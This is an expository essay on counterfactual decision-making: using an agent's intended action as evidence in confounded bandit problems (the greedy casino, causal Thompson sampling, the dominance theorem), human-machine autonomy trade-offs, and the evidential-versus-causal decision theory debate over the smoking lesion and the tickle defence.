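This is the average reward that agents who intend x' would get from doing x. In this notation X is the action the agent would take if nothing interfered, so X = x' has the same meaning as I = x' when the intended action has its own variable I. The agent conditions on its inclination and not on the action it finally takes, which matters for the philosophical dispute over whether one's own choice is evidence. For the casino the values are:

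| Intended machine | E[Y] if he plays M1 | E[Y] if he plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Following the rule therefore means switching in both cases, but not in every problem. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) describes a system in which a hidden coin toss influences an action so that the action always earns the reward when left alone. If anyone fixes the action from outside, it matches the coin only by luck and earns the reward half the time. An agent in that position should follow its inclination.

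The same averages give the effect of treatment on the treated, E[Y_x − Y_x' | X = x], where x is taking the treatment and x' is going without. If playing M1 is the treatment and playing M2 the alternative, the effect on those who choose M1 is 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.30. The effect on those who choose M2 would be 0.45 − 0.15 = +0.30. These cancel, so the average effect over all gamblers is zero, and the inspectors could see only that average. An average effect is useful for choosing a single treatment for everybody, but each gambler chooses only for himself, and he also knows which machine he intends to play, which the inspectors did not take into account.

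With two actions, an agent can calculate the values it needs by combining ordinary observations with an ordinary experiment. A randomly chosen person either intends x or intends x', so the average reward from assigning x is

E[Y | do(x)] = E[Y_x | X = x] P(x) + E[Y_x | X = x'] P(x')

where P(x) is the proportion of people who intend x. For people who would do x anyway, being made to do x changes nothing, so E[Y_x | X = x] equals the observed average E[Y | X = x]. Pearl calls this principle consistency. Only one unknown is left, and rearranging gives

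E[Y_x | X = x'] = (E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y | X = x] P(x)) / P(x')

In the casino, the reward for playing M1 after intending M2 is (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.225/0.5 = 0.45, which matches the payout table. The suspicious customers and the inspectors could therefore have found the best strategy by pooling their results, without learning about the sensors.

### Randomising within intention groups

With three or more actions, this calculation no longer works. Suppose a casino has three machines, and a third of the gamblers intend to play each one. Gamblers who choose the first machine win on it 15 per cent of the time, while gamblers randomly assigned to it win 30 per cent of the time. The other two groups must then win 37.5 per cent of the time on average when assigned to it. But both groups might win 37.5 per cent of the time, or one might win 15 per cent and the other 60. The equation has two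 unknowns, and no amount of ordinary observation and experiment can separate them without further assumptions.

The solution is a different experiment, in which the experimenter interrupts each agent just before it acts, records what it was about to do, and then chooses its actual action at random. She then computes the average reward for each pair of intended and realised actions. Each average estimates one value of E[Y_x | X = x'], so the agent can pick the action with the highest estimated reward given what it intends to do. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call this intention-specific randomisation, and later researchers call it counterfactual randomisation.

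An ordinary randomised trial becomes a trial of this kind if it also records what each participant intended to choose before randomisation. If the inspectors had asked each player which machine he intended to play before they tossed the coin, they could have detected the casino's scheme from their own data. Players whom the coin sent to their intended machine would have won 15 per cent of the time, and the rest 45 per cent.

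The same change could matter in medicine. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl imagine doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthy patients. These patients are well nourished and would recover without it, while poorer patients, who seldom get it, tend to react badly to it. The doctors' records therefore make the drug look better than it is. A randomised trial corrects this but loses the information about patients contained in the doctors' choices. A trial that also recorded what each doctor would have prescribed could correct the error and keep that information.

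An intended action can serve as evidence only under certain conditions. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* describes a man who turns a steering wheel and a computer in the wheel that senses which way he is turning it and makes the final decision. The paper assumes that the computer senses his choice accurately and that road conditions do not change before it acts. If interrupting the agent changed its circumstances, for example by sobering up a gambler, the intention would be evidence about a situation that no longer existed.

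The agent may also change its mind. It might intend M1, suspect that this is a mistake, settle on M2, and then waver again. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee handle this by recording only the choice the agent is about to carry out when it is interrupted, regardless of how it reached that choice. An ordinary experiment skips this process because a coin flip determines the action.

The experiment also requires more data as the number of actions grows, because the experimenter needs enough data on every pair of intended and realised action. Ten possible actions make a hundred such pairs. Ordinary observations can supply the ten pairs in which people did what they intended, but the other ninety require experiments.

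### Causal Thompson sampling

An agent that plays for its own money has to balance learning about the machines through random trials against using what it has already learned. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does this by keeping a probability distribution over each machine's win rate. The distribution starts broad and narrows as wins and losses accumulate. In each round, the agent draws one possible win rate at random from each machine's distribution and plays the machine with the higher draw. It therefore tries uncertain machines fairly often and gradually abandons those that prove bad.

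Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl adapt this method to the counterfactual decision criterion. Their version, causal Thompson sampling, keeps a separate distribution for every pair of intended and realised actions. It works as follows when there are two machines:

1. Before play begins, the program loads data from watching other gamblers. These data supply estimates for the two pairs in which the gambler does what he intended. In the casino both estimates are 0.15.
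2. At the start of each round, the program receives the intended action.
3. It looks up the estimated win rate for going against the intention, Q1, and for following it, Q2.
4. It computes a weight of 1 − |Q1 − Q2| and gives this weight to whichever machine has the lower estimate. The other machine has a weight of 1.
5. For each machine, it draws a possible win rate from the distribution for that machine and the current intention, and multiplies the draw by the machine's weight.
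6. It plays the machine with the larger product.
7. It records the win or loss under the pair of actions that occurred, which updates the estimate for the next round.

Suppose the estimates have reached 0.45 for going against the intention and 0.15 for following it. The intended machine then has a weight of 1 − (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.70. If the draws are 0.40 for the intended machine and 0.35 for the other, unweighted Thompson sampling would play the intended machine. The weight reduces 0.40 to 0.28, so the program plays the other machine.

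With the observational data, the program doesn't have to lose money to learn how badly it would do by following its inclination. The weights make it commit sooner to whichever machine is ahead. This usually helps, but it could prolong an early mistake if a run of bad luck made the better machine look worse.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the method in two simulations of 1,000 trials each and ran each simulation 1,000 times. They compared standard Thompson sampling, which ignores the intention; Thompson sampling with the intention as context, which keeps separate estimates for each intention but starts without data; and causal Thompson sampling. They measured regret, the total shortfall compared with always playing the machine that was better in the actual circumstances.

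The first simulation used the greedy casino. The second used different odds, under which one machine looks better in observational data and the other looks better in an experiment. Gamblers who choose M1 win 40 per cent of the time and those who choose M2 win 15 per cent, so M1 looks better in observational data. Random assignment yields 35 per cent on M1 and 37.5 per cent on M2, so M2 looks better in an experiment. The formula for two actions gives a win rate of (0.375 − 0.15 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.60 on M2 for gamblers who intend M1, and (0.35 − 0.40 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.30 on M1 for those who intend M2. Both groups do better by switching, so the best policy is to switch every time rather than always play the same machine, and it wins 45 per cent of the time.

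| Program | Mean regret in the casino | Mean regret with the second set of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| With the intention as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

Most of the reduction in regret comes from taking the intention into account. In the casino, this accounts for about 139 of the roughly 150 units of regret that causal Thompson sampling eliminates, or 93 per cent. With the second set of odds, it accounts for 89 per cent. Causal Thompson sampling also adds the observational data and the weights, but the simulations do not show how much each contributed.

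The gain from using the intention grows for as long as play continues, whereas observational data help mainly at the start. A program that ignores the intention in the casino wins 30 per cent of the time when it could win 45, so it misses out on 0.15 wins per trial, or 150 over 1,000 trials. With the second set of odds, it does best by settling on M2, and still falls short by 0.45 − 0.375 = 0.075 wins per trial. A program that uses the intention but starts without data makes most of its mistakes early on, while it is still learning, and observational data shorten that period.

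Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations between 14 and 18, about what luck alone would produce over 1,000 plays at these odds. The averages over 1,000 repetitions are much more precise, and the differences between the programs are far too large to be due to chance.

Many bandit algorithms already adjust their choices to context they can observe, such as a customer's age, and a learning program can use an agent's intention in much the same way once an experimenter has recorded it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee argue, however, that an intention differs from ordinary context. A customer's age is the same whether the customer or a coin makes the choice, but an ordinary experiment replaces the agent's own choice without recording what it would have been. This explains why an experimenter might never think to record the intention.

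In each trial, the simulation computes which machine a gambler would be inclined to play and gives the answer to the program, so none of these programs discovers its own intention. Of the four abilities in Pearl's challenge, the programs demonstrate only the last two, drawing inferences from an intention and letting the result change the action. The simulation supplies a perfectly accurate intention in time for the program to use it, which a real agent might find difficult to do for itself.

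### The dominance theorem

Part of the result holds for any odds, not just the casino's, which suit the argument unusually well. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that uses the intended action is never worse than the best policy that ignores it.

A policy that uses the intention gives, for each intended action x', the probability π(x | x') of doing x. Its expected reward is

the sum, over all x and x', of E[Y_x | X = x'] × π(x | x') × P(x')

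A policy that ignores the intention does x with some probability π(x). It is a special case of a policy that can use the intention, with π(x | x') = π(x) for every x'. Substituting this into the formula and summing over the intentions gives the sum, over all x, of E[Y_x] × π(x), which is what an agent that ignored its intention would expect. The best policy that can use the intention is therefore at least as good as the best one that ignores it.

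By the same argument, the best policy that uses the intention can't be worse than always following one's inclination, which is itself a policy that uses the intention. The theorem does not imply that using the intention will help. When no unobserved confounder influences both the intention and the outcome, the intention is independent of what each action would bring about, so E[Y_x | X = x'] equals E[Y_x] for every intended action x'. An agent that ignores its intentions can then do as well as one that uses them by performing each action equally often overall.

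Confounding is necessary for a gain, but not sufficient. An example from Park and Lee (2026), *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, shows this, although they use it for a different purpose. A clinic gives the oldest fifth of its patients treatment 0 and everyone else treatment 1. None of the oldest patients recovers under either treatment. Among all patients, 40 per cent would recover with treatment 0 and somewhat fewer, say 30 per cent, with treatment 1. The doctors' records show no recoveries with treatment 0 and 37.5 per cent with treatment 1, so the wrong treatment looks better.

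An observer who knew what the doctor intended would learn a good deal about the patient, but still could not do better than giving everyone treatment 0. If the doctor intended treatment 1, the patient is one of the younger four-fifths. By the formula for two actions, such a patient has a (0.40 − 0 × 0.2)/0.8 = 0.50 chance of recovery with treatment 0, against 0.375 with treatment 1. If the doctor intended treatment 0, neither treatment will work.

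Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee reuse the casino example to illustrate their theorem, and one passage compares 0.45 from switching with 0.15 from assigning a machine at random. The 0.15 must be a mistake, since both the original payout table and their own table a few pages earlier give 0.30. Switching therefore improves on random assignment by 0.15 per play, not 0.30, but the error doesn't affect the theorem.

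They also show that in some environments, an agent that ignores its intention earns on average at least 0.5 less per round than it could by using it, however long it learns. They cite the casino as an example, but the loss there is only 0.15. A loss of 0.5 does occur in a simpler environment, where an agent is equally likely to intend either of two actions and wins exactly when it takes the other one. It can win every time by switching, but only half the time if it ignores its intention.

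Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee give a learning algorithm for agents that use the intention. It runs a separate copy of a standard bandit method for each intended action. In each round, the copy for the current intention plays the machine with the highest payout rate that is plausible given the data. With K actions and T rounds, the total regret is guaranteed to be at most a constant times K√(T log T). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

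The theorem compares the best policies of each kind, not agents that are still learning. An agent that distinguishes K intentions has K times as many averages to estimate. If its intentions carry no useful information, or if it has only a few rounds to learn, it may do worse than an agent that ignores its intentions.

### Sequences of decisions

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee extend the theorem to agents that make many decisions in a row. At each step, the agent observes the current state, notes the action it intends, and then chooses the action it takes. That action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. They assume that the hidden factors at each step are independent of those at earlier steps and that the same rules apply throughout. Without hidden confounding, such a process is called a Markov decision process.

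Under these assumptions, the best policy that uses both the state and the intention at every step is never worse than the best one that uses only the state. As with a single decision, the proof is that an agent that can see its intentions can always ignore them. If there are no unobserved confounders, the two policies are again equally good.

An agent can also plan ahead with standard methods by treating the state and the intention as one larger state. The next state and intention then depend only on the current state, intention and action, so the agent does not need to remember anything earlier.

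This is compatible with the difficulty that *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* raises, that overriding one intention changes the situation in which the next one arises. That difficulty concerns the intentions an agent would have had if it had never interfered with itself, whereas the theorem concerns a policy that responds to each intention as it actually arises, including those that follow an override. The earlier paper shows that one can estimate the reward of such a policy from experiments. With two actions in a row, one estimates how often each first intention occurs, how often each second intention follows once the agent has overridden the first, and how often each resulting combination succeeds.

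Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee illustrate the theorem with a shop manager who decides when to restock. A fully automatic system would use only the stock level. A partly automatic one would also intercept each of the manager's decisions and use it as evidence. In their example, carrying out his decision brings the reward 10 per cent of the time and doing the opposite brings it 90 per cent of the time, so the best system reverses every decision he makes. It still needs his decisions because they carry information about conditions in the shop that it cannot observe.

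They also simulated a system that could consult the manager at only some of the steps. With a limit of 10 per cent of steps, it did only slightly better than a system that never consulted him. With a limit of 90 per cent, it did about as well as one that always consulted him. Here a machine reasons from a person's intention, so the mathematics applies equally well when the intention is not the reasoner's own.

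### Which counterfactuals an experiment can measure

Randomising within intention groups challenged the common view that no experiment could combine evidence of one action with the performance of a conflicting one. Shpitser and Pearl held this view in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012, first presented in 2007), where they worked out which counterfactuals one can still infer indirectly from experiments.

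The 2015 procedure measures one of these quantities directly. If a gambler is heading for M1 when the experimenter sends him to M2, his intention is evidence that he would have played M1. This works only if his intention reliably indicates what he would have done. According to Lee and Bareinboim, Forney and colleagues extended the approach to higher-dimensional counterfactuals in 2017. Forney and Bareinboim also used this kind of randomisation with Thompson sampling in 2019.

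In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which other counterfactuals an experimenter can measure directly. They call these counterfactuals realisable and give an algorithm that checks whether a given counterfactual is realisable. In their examples, a strategy based on realisable counterfactuals provably does at least as well as one based on observation or ordinary experiments.

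Whether an experiment can measure a counterfactual depends on what the experimenter can do. Park and Lee consider systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input. For example, an experimenter might show one member of a hiring panel an application under a man's name and another member the same application under a woman's name. She could then observe how the panel decides when its members believe different things about one applicant. She could not do this if every member had to see the same copy. Park and Lee therefore insist on stating which of these capabilities an experimenter has, because a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined even when the experimenter cannot measure it.

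*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) examines what else one can infer once such measurements are available. Earlier results on what one can infer assumed that all data come from observation and ordinary experiments.

No experiment can settle some counterfactuals. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives as an example the probability that a person would have one outcome under one action and the opposite outcome under another. A person takes only one of the two actions, whatever he intended, so even a perfect trial could not show whether Pearl's drug did nothing or killed some patients and saved as many others. An investigator can only make an assumption, such as that the drug harms nobody.

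The same limit applies in the casino. Of the gamblers who intend to play M1, 15 per cent would win on it and 45 per cent would win on M2. No experiment can show how many would lose on M1 but win on M2. If everyone who would win on M1 would also win on M2, the figure is 45 − 15 = 30 per cent. If nobody would win on both, it is 45 per cent. A gambler who has just lost on M1 might want to know this figure to judge how likely he would have been to win on M2. He does not need it to choose a machine, because the counterfactual decision criterion uses only the two win rates, which he can measure.

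## When an intention tells an agent something new

A gambler in the greedy casino gains by consulting his inclination because it depends on his drunkenness and the blinking lights, which also set his odds, and because he doesn't take those two factors into account himself. In general, an intended action is useful evidence only if:

1. it depends on something that affects how the available actions would turn out, and
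2. the part of the agent that deliberates does not already have that information.

A man's inclination to bet on red may depend on the colour of his tie, but the tie has no effect on the roulette wheel, so he learns nothing about the wheel from his inclination. A woman reaches for her umbrella because she sees dark clouds, which affect whether she will get wet. But she can already see the clouds, so she learns nothing more about the rain by noticing that she is about to take the umbrella.

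To put this formally, let S be everything the deliberating part sees. Suppose the intention I depends only on S and on some random influence N that has no connection with anything else. Once S is known, only N can still make a difference to I, and N has no bearing on the outcome. So for every action x, and every intention i that can occur together with s,

E[Y_x | S = s, I = i] = E[Y_x | S = s]

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove a version of this result and illustrate it with a sport like football. A player shoots exactly when he is healthy and close to the goal. His shot scores only if he is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is injured. The player and the goalkeeper are each injured half the time. The coach sees that the player is close but does not know whether he is healthy, so he puts the chance that a shot would score at 1/4. If the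 coach sees that the player is not going to shoot, he can infer that the player is injured, and the chance falls to 0. If he sees that the player is about to shoot, it rises to 1/2. The player knows his own health, so he can reach the same figures without considering whether he is inclined to shoot.

The result concerns the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign. Schulte and Poupart mention the board game Go, in which both players see the whole position. A master's intended move therefore adds no information, in the theorem's sense, to what the board shows. Yet a beginner seeing the same board would learn a great deal from knowing that move, because he cannot work out the consequences himself. A well-trained intuition could help an agent's slower deliberation in the same way. An intention can therefore be informative for a limited reasoner if it reflects something that deliberation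 has not worked out, even when the reasoner already has the information needed to do so.

### A hidden coin

A smaller example than the casino illustrates both conditions. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. Let U = 1 for heads and U = 0 for tails. The agent chooses X = 0 or X = 1 and wins if its choice differs from U. Some process inside the agent responds to the coin and produces an inclination I, which matches U 80 per cent of the time.

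| What the agent does | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Follows its inclination | 20% |
| Ignores its inclination | 50% |
| Opposes its inclination | 80% |
| Sees the coin and chooses the other value | 100% |

If the agent is inclined towards 1, the coin is heads with probability 0.8, so choosing 0 wins 80 per cent of the time and choosing 1 wins 20 per cent. An agent that has seen heads is certain to win by choosing 0, whatever it was inclined to do. Its inclination then adds no useful information, although it still matches the coin as often as before.

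If the inclination matches the coin with probability q, opposing it wins with probability q and following it wins with probability 1 − q. Choosing the better of the two raises the probability of winning by |q − 1/2| compared with ignoring the inclination. An inclination that matches the coin 20 per cent of the time is therefore as informative as one that matches it 80 per cent of the time, and an inclination is useless only if it matches exactly 50 per cent of the time.

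The agent can find out whether its inclination is worth consulting without seeing the coin. It wins 20 per cent of the time when it acts on its inclination and 50 per cent when it chooses at random. Bareinboim and colleagues suggested in 2015 that such a gap may carry information about the hidden factors. With two actions, if there is no gap for either, the intention doesn't help predict average rewards. With three or more, differences between cases with different intentions can cancel out, so the agent has to compare results separately for each intention.

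### When training changes the inclination

Now suppose that training builds the correction into the inclination. Each time the agent opposes its inclination and wins, training makes it more inclined towards the winning action. Eventually the inclination reverses and matches the coin only 20 per cent of the time, so following it wins 80 per cent of the time. An agent that still opposes its inclination undoes the correction and wins only 20 per cent of the time.

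Experience would correct the old rule, but perhaps slowly. Suppose the agent opposed its inclination for 1,000 rounds before a sudden change, winning about 800 of them, and judges the rule by its average result over all rounds. After the change it wins about 200 of the next 1,000 rounds, and its average falls to 50 per cent only at the end of them. Bareinboim and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 sequential results by assuming that the process producing the intentions stays the same.

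Training also limits how much an agent can gain by overriding its inclinations. If training has made an inclination the best response to the information it draws on, deliberation can improve on it only by adding other information. In every situation that leads to a given intention, the intended action is at least as good as the alternatives, so it is also at least as good on average across those situations. The gamblers in the casino had no such training, and the managers set the odds to exploit their habits. A machine trained on the task it performs may seldom have such badly adapted inclinations.

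### Are a program's intentions open to it?

Schulte and Poupart doubt that a program would learn anything from its own intentions. They distinguish online learning, in which a program learns from its own actions, from offline learning, in which it learns from records of what others did. A program's decisions depend on its observations, possibly with some randomness added. When it learns online, it has access to those observations, so no hidden factor can influence both its actions and its rewards. Knowing what it intended therefore adds nothing to knowing what it observed.

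Schulte and Poupart apply this to the drunken gambler. People may be unaware of what causes their intentions, which they say raises deep questions about free will. But a program's interface defines its possible inputs, and therefore the causes of its outputs. They conclude that those causes are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program.

The objection does not apply to all counterfactual reasoning. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal decides not to shoot, and a moment later his team scores. He can infer that the goalkeeper is injured and that his own shot would certainly have scored. Beforehand, he could only have put the chance at 1/2. He learns this from the outcome, which he could not have observed when he decided.

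Bareinboim and colleagues agree with the mathematics, since in their theory too an agent gains nothing from using its intention as evidence unless there is an unobserved confounder. The disagreement is about whether machines have such confounders, which depends on how the machines are built.

One part of a machine could learn something from an intention formed by another part. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast controller, which sees the full camera image and proposes steering commands, and a planner, which receives only a map, the robot's speed and the proposed command. If the controller tends to steer wide on wet roads, the planner can infer from a wide turn that the road is probably wet and that braking will take longer. The command gives the planner new information because the planner, which does the deliberating, doesn't have the camera image. A large neural network might be divided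 in a similar way without being designed to be, though experiments are needed to find out how much language models can read of their own internal states.

This reply works only if the proposed command reaches the planner before the robot acts, but the information the command is based on does not. That information must affect the outcome, and the planner must have no other way of getting it. The controller and the planner must also count as one agent, since otherwise the planner is interpreting another system's intention.

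For the intention to be worth using, it must also be impractical to give the planner the missing information directly, perhaps because the planner cannot process a full camera image or because nobody knows which of the controller's internal values matter. In the coin game, an agent that opposes its inclination wins 80 per cent of the time, but one that sees the coin always wins, so a designer who could show the agent the coin should do so.

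The objection is therefore strong against ordinary reinforcement learning programs, in which a single policy reads a single list of observations. It is weaker against machines with separate parts, but anyone who makes that reply needs to show that one part lacks information that another part uses.

### Is an intention just another context variable?

Another objection is that an intention can be informative without being anything special. One of the anonymous reviewers of the 2015 paper wrote that if an agent can measure its intention before acting, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a familiar problem in which a learner sees some relevant fact, such as a customer's age, before each choice. Bareinboim and colleagues conceded that algorithms for contextual bandits can solve the problem by treating the intention as context, which they called the essence of their proposal. They claimed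 to have added the distinction between intended and executed actions, a way of using it to learn from observational data, and an algorithm that does both.

The best part of this answer is its use of observational data. To learn from past cases how a customer's age matters, a program needs a record of each customer's age, but it does not need a separate record of intentions. People who act freely do what they intend, so a list of their actions is also a list of their intentions.

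The reviewer also asked why the version that treated the intention as context was not given the observational data in the simulations, and thought that with those data it should do at least as well as the causal version. This is a fair criticism of the comparison. But to supply the data, a programmer would first have to realise that freely chosen actions reveal intentions, which is the causal reasoning the paper recommends.

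Bareinboim and colleagues also replied that some variables are unsafe to use as context, and that identifying them requires knowing how the data arose. Schulte and Poupart describe an example, from work by De Haan and colleagues, in which driving records include the state of the car's own brake light. Braking turns the light on, but if the records are too coarse to show which came first, the driver appears to be responding to the light. A program could then learn to brake when its brake light is on. An intention doesn't have this problem, because it comes before the action actually taken and is not an effect of it.

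Another reviewer pointed out that a standard algorithm would do well in the casino if it chose between following and opposing the gambler's intuition instead of between the two machines. The same is true of the coin game. But this approach still requires someone to know the intention, and it fails when the agent should follow one inclination and oppose another. The reviewer also worried about problems in which intuition is irrelevant to the payoff. In those problems, the inclination does not meet the first condition, and keeping track of it only slows learning.

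Once an agent knows its intention, it uses that intention in the calculation like any other context. The intention differs from other context in how the agent can obtain it and which existing data reveal it.

### Which intention counts?

An agent that wavers forms several intentions, and it is unclear which one it should use as evidence. Bareinboim and colleagues count only the last one before the interruption.

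The answer seems to lead to a regress. In the coin game, an agent inclined towards 1 applies the rule and decides on 0. If 0 is now its intention, applying the rule again leads it to choose 1, and so on without end. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with an action as both its input and its output looks self-referential, but they reply that the two are different variables. The input comes from the process that would have determined the action if nobody had interfered, and the output comes from the rule. The agent therefore applies the rule once, to a choice that the rule did not produce.

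This works as long as the agent can tell where the original process ends and the rule begins. If it has used the rule so often that its first thoughts already include the correction, its final choice before the interruption will include it too, and applying the rule again will undo the correction. This happens in the coin game after training, where the old rule wins 20 per cent of the time. An agent should therefore interrupt itself at the same stage of deliberation when using its statistics as when collecting them.

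An agent's first impulse can be more informative than its final choice. Suppose the first impulse matches the coin 80 per cent of the time, and the agent then changes its mind half the time, at random. Its final choice matches the coin only half the time and so is useless as evidence, but the agent could still win 80 per cent of the time by opposing its first impulse. An agent that remembered both could do at least as well as with either alone. The final choice has the advantage of being what the agent would have done, so records of ordinary behaviour reveal it, whereas they do not reveal passing impulses.

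### Autonomy and performance

All of this assumes that the agent knows its intention. In their rebuttal to the reviewers, Bareinboim and colleagues said that this is not a strong assumption in many settings, because one can interrupt a reasoning agent before it acts and treat its choice as its intention. Their simulations do not test this, because the simulator gives the learner its intention. The algorithms in the 2026 text include an instruction to "perceive", "receive" or "intercept" the intended action, but the text does not explain how a machine would do so for itself.

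In the 2026 text, the intention often comes from a person. The manager in the restocking example bases his decision on the stock level and one hidden factor that the system cannot otherwise measure. He does so in a way that lets the system work out the hidden factor exactly from the stock level and his decision.

Bareinboim and colleagues infer a trade-off between autonomy and performance. A fully autonomous system does not need a human operator, but it loses whatever information the operator's intentions carry. They therefore recommend continuing to use human intuition as long as it draws on relevant information, even after the machine has finished learning.

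They also consider compromises, such as a self-driving car that may ask for the driver's input no more than 10 per cent of the time. At each step, the system decides from the current state alone whether to consult the person. If it does, it can use their intention to choose an action. Otherwise, it must choose without knowing that intention.

In the coin game, when the operator has the inclination and the machine does not, the machine wins less often the more autonomously it acts. If it consults him in a fraction d of the rounds and does the opposite of what he intends, it wins with probability 0.8d + 0.5(1 − d), or 0.5 + 0.3d. Its chance of winning is 50 per cent if it never consults him, 53 per cent if it consults him 10 per cent of the time, 65 per cent if it consults him half the time, and 77 per cent if it consults him 90 per cent of the time. Every round of the coin game is alike, but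 the restocking system could save its questions for the stock levels at which the manager's answer matters most.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that an agent that ignores intentions falls short of optimal behaviour by a fixed amount in some environments (at least 0.08 per step in their result for sequences of decisions). They do not show how common such environments are, so they go too far when they say that such an agent is confined to suboptimal behaviour in almost all cases. The trade-off also depends on the operator having information that the machine lacks, since a machine that could see the coin would win every time without him.

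None of this shows that a machine has informative intentions of its own. When a machine replaces the manager, his intentions are no longer there, and any intentions the machine has come from a different process with different inputs. Someone would have to show that this process responds to something relevant that the machine's deliberation lacks, and that the deliberating part can detect the resulting intention in time to use it.

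The agent would also have to detect its inclination fairly accurately. If the agent in the coin game misreads its inclination 10 per cent of the time, the inclination it thinks it has matches the coin with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so opposing it wins 74 per cent of the time instead of 80. If the agent misreads its inclination half the time, it wins no more often than if it ignored the inclination. A direct test would be to hide the coin from the deliberating part, give it no outside report of the inclination, and check whether it still wins more than half the time.

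## Whether one's own choice is evidence about the world

In the coin game, an agent treats its inclination as evidence about the hidden coin and then makes whichever choice is more likely to win, without treating that choice as further evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should ever treat its own choice as evidence about the world, and the two main theories of rational choice imply different answers.

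Evidential decision theory weighs each possible outcome of an act by its probability given that the agent performs the act. If U(y) is the utility of outcome y, meaning how much the agent values it, then the value of doing x is

the sum, over all y, of P(Y = y | X = x) × U(y)

Causal decision theory weighs each outcome by how likely the act would be to bring it about. In the notation of causal models, the value of doing x is

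the sum, over all y, of P(Y = y | do(x)) × U(y)

Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) distinguishes an act's evidential value from its causal value. The evidential value measures how good the news would be that the agent will perform the act, and the causal value measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals. Causal decision theorists have several formulas, some without the do-operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these formulas give the same advice in cases that meet their background assumptions.

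Causal and evidential decision theory usually agree. Studying makes a student more likely to pass an exam, and learning that she will study is evidence that she will pass. The theories can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Evidential decision theory has the advantage of not needing the concept of causation, which some philosophers, including Bertrand Russell, have thought too confused to use.

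### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers still use a thought experiment in which the companies were right, called the smoking lesion, although the common cause is often a gene.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the case numbers. The agent mildly enjoys smoking and very much wants to avoid cancer:

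| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 1 | −9 |
| Abstains | 0 | −10 |

He believes that 80 per cent of smokers get cancer and only 20 per cent of non-smokers do, entirely because of the gene. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−9) = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Under evidential decision theory, it seems he should abstain.

Let p be the probability that he will get cancer. Causal decision theory uses the same p for both options because smoking does not affect it. Smoking is therefore worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p and abstaining is worth −10p, so smoking is better by 1 whatever p is.

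Nearly everyone who discusses the case thinks he should smoke. If he abstains, he gives up a pleasure and avoids some bad news about his genes, but his genes stay the same.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists reply that their theory also recommends smoking, once the case is realistic. Ellery Eells developed this reply in 1982, and Arif Ahmed defended it in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). It is known as the tickle defence, after the noticeable urge, or tickle, on which it relies:

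1. The gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a desire to smoke.
2. The agent knows whether he has this desire.
3. Once he knows that, his smoking or abstaining tells him nothing more about whether he has the gene.

Suppose the agent feels the desire, and that 80 per cent of people who feel it get cancer, whether or not they give in to it. Smoking is still worth −7 to him. But abstaining is now worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−10) = −8 instead of −2, because a man who resists the urge is as likely to have the gene as one who gives in. He should therefore smoke, according to evidential decision theory.

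Bas van Fraassen challenged the first premise with the example of a gene that also affects whether someone who intends to smoke does so. If two people felt the same urge and formed the same intention, but only one ended up smoking, that person would be more likely to have the gene. Ahmed replies that the agent then cannot directly choose whether to smoke. He can only choose whether to try, and trying is not evidence of the gene. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of this chapter of Ahmed's book, accepts the reply because the gene interferes after the agent has made his choice, by affecting whether he does what he intended.

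The second premise is more vulnerable. David Lewis conceded in 1981 that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who cannot tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have causes besides their beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that a fair comparison applies each theory to an agent who can supply the information it needs. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* points out, however, that an agent can choose what is best by his actual beliefs and desires without knowing what they are. Evidential decision theory applies to such an agent too, and many psychologists would say people are often like this.

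Ahmed suggests that an agent who did not know about his desire could discover it by deliberating. As he decides to smoke, he becomes confident that he will, and so learns that he has the desire. But he learns this too late for it to guide his choice. While he is undecided, smoking would still be bad news. Once he is certain that he will smoke, abstaining has probability zero, so evidential decision theory can no longer assign it a value.

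Ahmed also tries to do without the second premise. Suppose the agent knows that smoking would be bad news, and that if he abstains, he will do so for that reason. Then abstaining would show only that he follows evidential decision theory, not that he lacks the gene, so smoking would not be bad news after all.

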